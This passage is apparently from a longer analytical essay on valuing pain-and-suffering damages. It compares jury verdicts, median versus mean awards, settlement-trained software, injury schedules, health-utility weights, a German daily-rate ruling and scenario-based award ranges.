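A claimant who settles gives up the right to ask a jury for money. A fair settlement is roughly what that right was worth, which is why Romano and Hunter treat verdicts as the best evidence. Jurors also consider the particular person. When a claimant explains that she can no longer lift her daughter, they can put a value on that even though no form has a box for it.

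Jurors seem to respond to the severity of the harm. In the Florida and Kansas City verdicts that Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein collected, a nine-point severity scale explained about 40% of the variation in awards. In later research that Avraham cites, people's own ratings of severity explained 61% to 74%, though some of that increase would be expected if the same people gave both the ratings and the awards. Jurors, judges and lawyers on both sides also largely agree about which injuries are worse, but they disagree about how much money to award.

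For the most serious permanent injuries, jury verdicts ranged from about $147,000 to $18.1 million. Differences in age and medical needs explain some of that gap, but jurors may also consider things the law tells them to ignore, such as whether the defendant is a company. In *Making the System Work Better*, Blumstein (2005) suspects that jurors are tempted to award more when they know an insurer will pay.

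One argument for jury-based software is that it averages many verdicts, so a claimant's award doesn't depend on drawing a harsh or generous jury. But averaging doesn't remove bias in the verdicts, which was the French data protection authority's concern about DataJust.

Averaging also gives up one of the reasons for admiring juries, their attention to a particular person, because a program that predicts what juries give people with similar records treats the plaintiff as a statistic. Blumstein contrasts a little girl at the bottom of a well, whom people will rescue at any cost, with the unnamed miners whom an extra safety inspector might save. A trial is always about an identified person like the girl, and Blumstein thinks this makes it hard for jurors to keep the cost to everyone else in mind.

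### The average award or the middle one

A programmer told to copy juries still has to decide how to turn differing awards into one figure. Suppose five juries decide claims that look identical on file, and award $10,000, $10,000, $12,000, $15,000 and $153,000. The median is $12,000 and the mean is $40,000. The table compares a program that always pays the median with one that always pays the mean. Root mean squared error squares the gap between each payment and the jury's award before averaging, so one huge gap counts for far more than several small ones.

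| Payment on every claim | Total for five claims | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 (median) | $60,000 | $29,600 | about $63,100 |
| $40,000 (mean) | $200,000 | $45,200 | about $56,500 |

If a programmer sets the software to minimize mean absolute error, it will predict the median award, and the insurer will pay 70% less than the juries did, even if nobody intends that. Pu and colleagues found the same pattern in real awards in the Strasbourg test. Guessing the median for every case gave a mean absolute error about €3,900 lower than guessing the mean, though guessing the mean gave a slightly lower squared error.

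Which figure is fairer depends on why one award was $153,000. If all five people had the same injury and one of them met a generous jury, each could expect an average of $40,000 before legal costs when they went to court, so $12,000 is a bad offer. Avraham reports the economist Patricia Danzon's argument that people who dislike risk would rather have the average for certain than gamble on the whole range. The average also matters to a company deciding how much to spend on safety, because it has to pay all the claims, not just the typical one.

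But perhaps the fifth person was hurt much worse, in a way the file doesn't show. Then $12,000 is about right for the other four, while $40,000 overpays each of them by at least $25,000 and leaves the fifth $113,000 short. Someone would have to read the trial records to find out which explanation is right, because the five numbers alone aren't enough.

The mean seems the better default when nobody can tell which claimant is the fifth one, because the insurer then pays the group as much in total as juries would have. Identifying that claimant would be much better than using the mean.

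The 2026 tort law conference paper *Assessment of damages ex machina?* argues that assessing damages is "not merely a prediction problem", and the choice between these two figures illustrates this. An estimate for repairing a dented car can be checked against the garage's invoice, but an estimate for bereavement or a ruined reputation can only be compared with what earlier judges decided. The paper concludes that software should support human decisions and not replace them. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much an adjuster can rely on the program before the program is making the decision.

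### Past settlements as the model

The best argument for copying settlements is that both sides chose them over going to trial, at a price that already allows for the risk of losing and the cost of lawyers. Insurers and claimants can also agree more quickly if they both know the going rate. Blumstein argues that predictable awards in general help cases settle more quickly, because lawyers find it hard to settle a case when they have no idea what it is worth.

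The fairness of a settlement depends on each side's bargaining position. In the earlier example of a claim that both sides expected to bring $30,000 at trial, any settlement between $20,000 and $40,000 suited both of them better than going to court. If most claimants need money soon, settlements will cluster near the bottom of that range, perhaps at $22,000. Software trained on those settlements will price the injury at $22,000, and a patient claimant who could have held out for $35,000 will start from an offer based on what people in a hurry accepted.

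An insurer could train the program only on claims where the claimant had a lawyer. That would help, but lawyers turn down many small claims, so the sample would contain little data on the claimants who most need a fair starting offer.

### The case for a schedule

Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein disliked the idea of one fixed price for each injury. They feared it would cut payments, weaken the incentive to be careful, and treat people with unusual losses unfairly. Avraham describes the alternatives they offered. One was a table of standard awards by age and severity. Another gave jurors a set of written scenarios as a guide, each describing a typical injured person and a matching award. A third set a floor and a ceiling for every combination of age and severity.

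All of these would give jurors the reference points they now lack. A table also treats people with the same injury alike and lets a claimant know roughly what to expect before hiring anyone. Voters can blame the people who wrote it, which they can't do with an insurer's private curve.

A schedule's injury categories can be too broad. Avraham discusses two New York cases in which a court awarded $1 million for future pain to someone who had lost two toes and $100,000 to someone with permanent back pain. Both injuries belong in category five of the nine-point scale. A table built on that scale must either allow a tenfold range within the category, which gives little guidance, or assign both people the same amount. Finer categories would separate the two injuries, but someone would have to define each category and justify its amount.

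The other worry is political influence. Avraham expects insurers to lobby whoever sets the amounts, and England's ministers considered insurance premiums when they set the whiplash tariff.

Blumstein replies that American reformers are really choosing between a schedule and a cap on awards, rather than between a schedule and a free jury. Many states already had caps when he proposed his scenarios, and he hoped that a better structure would prevent more. A cap does the most harm to people with brain damage or paralysis, because their awards are the ones that reach it, whereas a schedule can apply to everyone. A low schedule is also easier to attack than a low curve because critics can read it, though they can't necessarily change it, as English lawyers found when they asked for annual increases.

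Avraham's deeper objection is that adopting a schedule leaves open how to set its amounts. If legislators copy past awards, they also copy any errors in them. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, makes this complaint about severe injuries, which he thinks juries undercompensate. Avraham answers that a legislature aware of the problem could raise those amounts. That's true, but the legislature would need some idea of how much to raise them.

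### Pricing the loss itself

Under Geistfeld's own method, jurors would ask how much a person of average wealth would have paid before the accident to remove the risk that caused the pain, then divide that sum by the probability of the injury. Someone who would pay $5 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of an injury implicitly values avoiding the injury at $50,000. A company that has to pay $50,000 each time it causes the injury then has reason to spend as much on safety as its customers would have wanted.

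People are bad at putting a price on small risks. Avraham asked participants how much they would add to the price of $800 tires for insurance against pain and suffering if the tires failed. They offered $266 for cover with an expected value of $1. They seemed to choose a reasonable-looking share of the price, typically 25% to 35%, and ignore the odds. Buying insurance isn't the same as paying to remove a risk, but jurors would need the same feel for small probabilities. Avraham also worries about double counting, because what someone would pay to stop a ladder collapsing includes the hospital bills they would avoid, which the court awards separately.

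Geistfeld fairly answers part of this by pointing out that survey respondents have to imagine an injury, while jurors have spent days hearing about a real one.

Health economists avoid asking about money. Studdert, Kachalia and colleagues (2011) argue in *Rationalizing Noneconomic Damages* that the most promising basis for a schedule is health utility, a measure of how much a medical condition reduces a person's quality of life. Carvalho, Fish and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in *Feasibility of a Health-Utility Approach to Quantifying Noneconomic Losses from Personal Injury*. They described pairs of people with different permanent conditions to more than 4,100 Australians and asked which person in each pair had the better quality of life.

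Each answer ranks two conditions, and thousands of these rankings together produce a scale. The more people agree on which person to pick, the farther apart the two conditions end up. The researchers calculated a severity weight for each of 48 conditions, on a scale from perfect health to a state as bad as being dead. They then showed how the weights could define the tiers of a schedule.

The dollar value of a healthy year has to come from another source, as Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge. If an injury has an assumed weight of 0.1, where 0 is perfect health and 1 is as bad as death, someone with 30 years left to live loses 0.1 × 30, or three years of healthy life. One way to price a year is to divide an economist's estimate of the value of a life by, say, 40 years. In a study that Geistfeld uses as an example, workers earned an extra $43.40 a year for each additional death per 100,000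 workers, which implies $4.34 million per life. Other estimates in Avraham's review range from $600,000 to $16.2 million.

| Value of a life | Value of one year | Award for the injury |
|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| $4.34 million | $108,500 | $325,500 |
| $16.2 million | $405,000 | $1,215,000 |

These amounts are in decades-old dollars, and the 40 years was chosen for convenience, but the width of the range matters more. The survey can show that this injury is twice as bad as one with a weight of 0.05, but not whether to value it at $45,000 or $1.2 million.

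The survey also left out temporary injuries, because Australian courts and compensation schemes generally don't pay for pain from them. A schedule for American car accidents would need weights for sore necks first. Researchers could value a sore neck by multiplying a weight by the months it lasts, instead of by decades.

Another choice is whether the weights should measure only suffering or also lost abilities. *Pain and suffering awards* (2008) argues that compensation should be larger than felt suffering alone would justify, because people reasonably care about what they can do, even when losing an ability hardly changes how happy they are. A man who has adapted cheerfully to a wheelchair, for example, has still lost the use of his legs. The article proposes splitting the valuation into three judgments and giving each to the group best able to make it. Respondents to Carvalho and colleagues'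 question about quality of life could likewise count lost abilities as well as pain.

### A daily rate in a German court

German judges have tested a formula on a real claim. In December 2012 a car skidded onto the hard shoulder of a motorway and hit a man who had stopped to help after an accident. He spent more than 500 days in hospital over two years and lost his lower right leg. The trial court awarded him €100,000 for pain. The appeal court in Frankfurt instead used daily rates of €100 for a general hospital ward and €40 for total disability afterwards. It rated him 60% disabled, so each day after hospital came to €24.

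| Period | Days | Rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 512 | €100 | €51,200 |
| Rest of his expected life | 8,978 | €24 | €215,472 |
| Total | 9,490 | | €266,672 |

The court then reduced the total to €200,000, because earlier illnesses might shorten his life or disable him anyway. It defended the formula by arguing that well over 90% of injury claims settle out of court, so injured people need a transparent way to work out what they are owed. The same reasoning supports a public calculator or an honest version of Colossus.

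In February 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2022), overturned the award and sent the case back. It held that judges must weigh all the circumstances together and set a single sum, which cannot be strictly calculated. The formula paid €100 for any day on an ordinary ward, whether the patient was under observation or had multiple severe injuries. It also ignored how losing a leg affects different people. An athlete who has to find a new career loses more than an office worker who can return to the same job, and the Frankfurt judges had made no findings about how this man lived.

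The BGH criticized the rates themselves most strongly. They are tied to average income, and the court found them impossible to follow because the same appeal court had used much higher percentages in 2018 and had given no convincing reason for either set. With the 2018 percentages (10% of average monthly income for a ward day and 7% for a day of total disability), this man's total would have been about €1.14 million, more than four times as much.

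In March 2022 a second ruling, BGH (2022), held that the daily rate was unsuitable for permanent injuries, even as a check on a figure reached another way.

The objection to arbitrary rates is convincing. The objection about individual lives is less convincing, because a judge can adjust for individual circumstances at a later step of the method, and the Frankfurt court could have used that step for the man's daily life as well as his illnesses. The ruling also doesn't help the people in the 90%, who have to guess what a judge would make of all the circumstances. Because it interprets a statute that calls for fair compensation, the ruling limits judges, but parliament could presumably still enact a table, as Italy's government did.

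### Ranges and reasons

Most of these arguments are more compatible than their proponents suggest. People agree about which injuries are worse, so a human or a program can rank them, but they disagree about how much money each is worth, so a public body should set the amounts openly. Any table will fail to account for someone like the athlete, so it must allow exceptions.

Blumstein's scenario proposal has this shape. With ten categories, a trial would go like this:

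1. The jury places the injury in one of the ten, mainly by severity.
2. It reads ten scenarios for that category and picks the one closest to the plaintiff.
3. Only then does it see the amounts for that scenario: a floor, a ceiling, the median, and the 25th and 75th percentiles.
4. An award between the 25th and 75th percentiles is presumed valid. A jury that goes outside them has to explain itself to the judge, and a higher court can review the explanation.

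Hiding the amounts until the third step stops jurors from choosing a scenario because of the amount attached to it. The same precaution would have been useful in Colossus, if it is true that adjusters reran claims until they got the figure they needed.

The design comes from the federal sentencing guidelines for criminal cases. The US Supreme Court made those advisory in 2005 because mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, but Blumstein thinks that decision doesn't threaten guidelines for civil awards.

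The effect of requiring explanations depends heavily on how judges treat them. In the example of the five juries, the 25th and 75th percentiles are $10,000 and $15,000, so only the jury that awarded $153,000 would have to explain its award. If its reasons are good, the award stands and the fifth claimant gets what she needs. If juries learn to avoid explaining by stopping at $15,000, the five awards total $62,000 instead of $200,000.

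Recalculating the range from new awards could make this worse. Suppose awards are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000 and the range covers the middle half, $25,000 to $75,000. If new awards are spread evenly within that range, the next range is $37,500 to $62,500, and the width halves again with each recalculation. Blumstein would let the ranges reflect estimates of the value of life and legislators' judgment as well as past awards, which would prevent this narrowing.

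Avraham thinks scenarios would cost too much to write and be too hard for jurors to use. He proposes a simpler method, in which jurors would multiply the medical costs by a published factor, adjusted for age, and could depart from the result when justice required. In his illustrative table, the factor is 0.5 for costs up to $100,000 and 0.75 for the next band. The broken femur described earlier, with $35,000 in medical bills, would bring $17,500 for pain, close to the $20,000 that the insurance industry's average implies.

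Under this method, a medical bill of $100,000 would bring $50,000 for pain and suffering, but a bill one dollar higher would bring $75,000. Worse, scans that find nothing still raise the award, and law firms now have software that looks for missing scans.

Software may have weakened the cost objection since 2006. Matching a medical file to the closest of a hundred scenarios is mostly reading, which language models do well. They can also help with rules that list factors but give no prices. Araujo (2025), who works at a Brazilian labor court, describes in *Soppia* structured prompts that take a language model through all 12 criteria in Brazil's labor code for non-pecuniary damages. The prompts make it harder to overlook a criterion and let a judge see how the model handled each one, but they don't show that the model gives the criteria the right weight.

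An equivalent rule for insurance claims would require a published range for each scenario and written reasons to the claimant for any offer below the 25th percentile. The adjuster would choose the scenario before the program displayed any amounts. The claimant could then argue about whether the description matches her injury, which she knows more about than anyone.

The insurer's obvious response would be to offer everyone exactly the 25th percentile, since it would not have to explain that offer. A regulator could catch this by dividing the insurer's total payments by the total of the published averages for the same scenarios. This is the payment rate from Allstate's agreement, except that it uses a public figure instead of the insurer's own recommendation.
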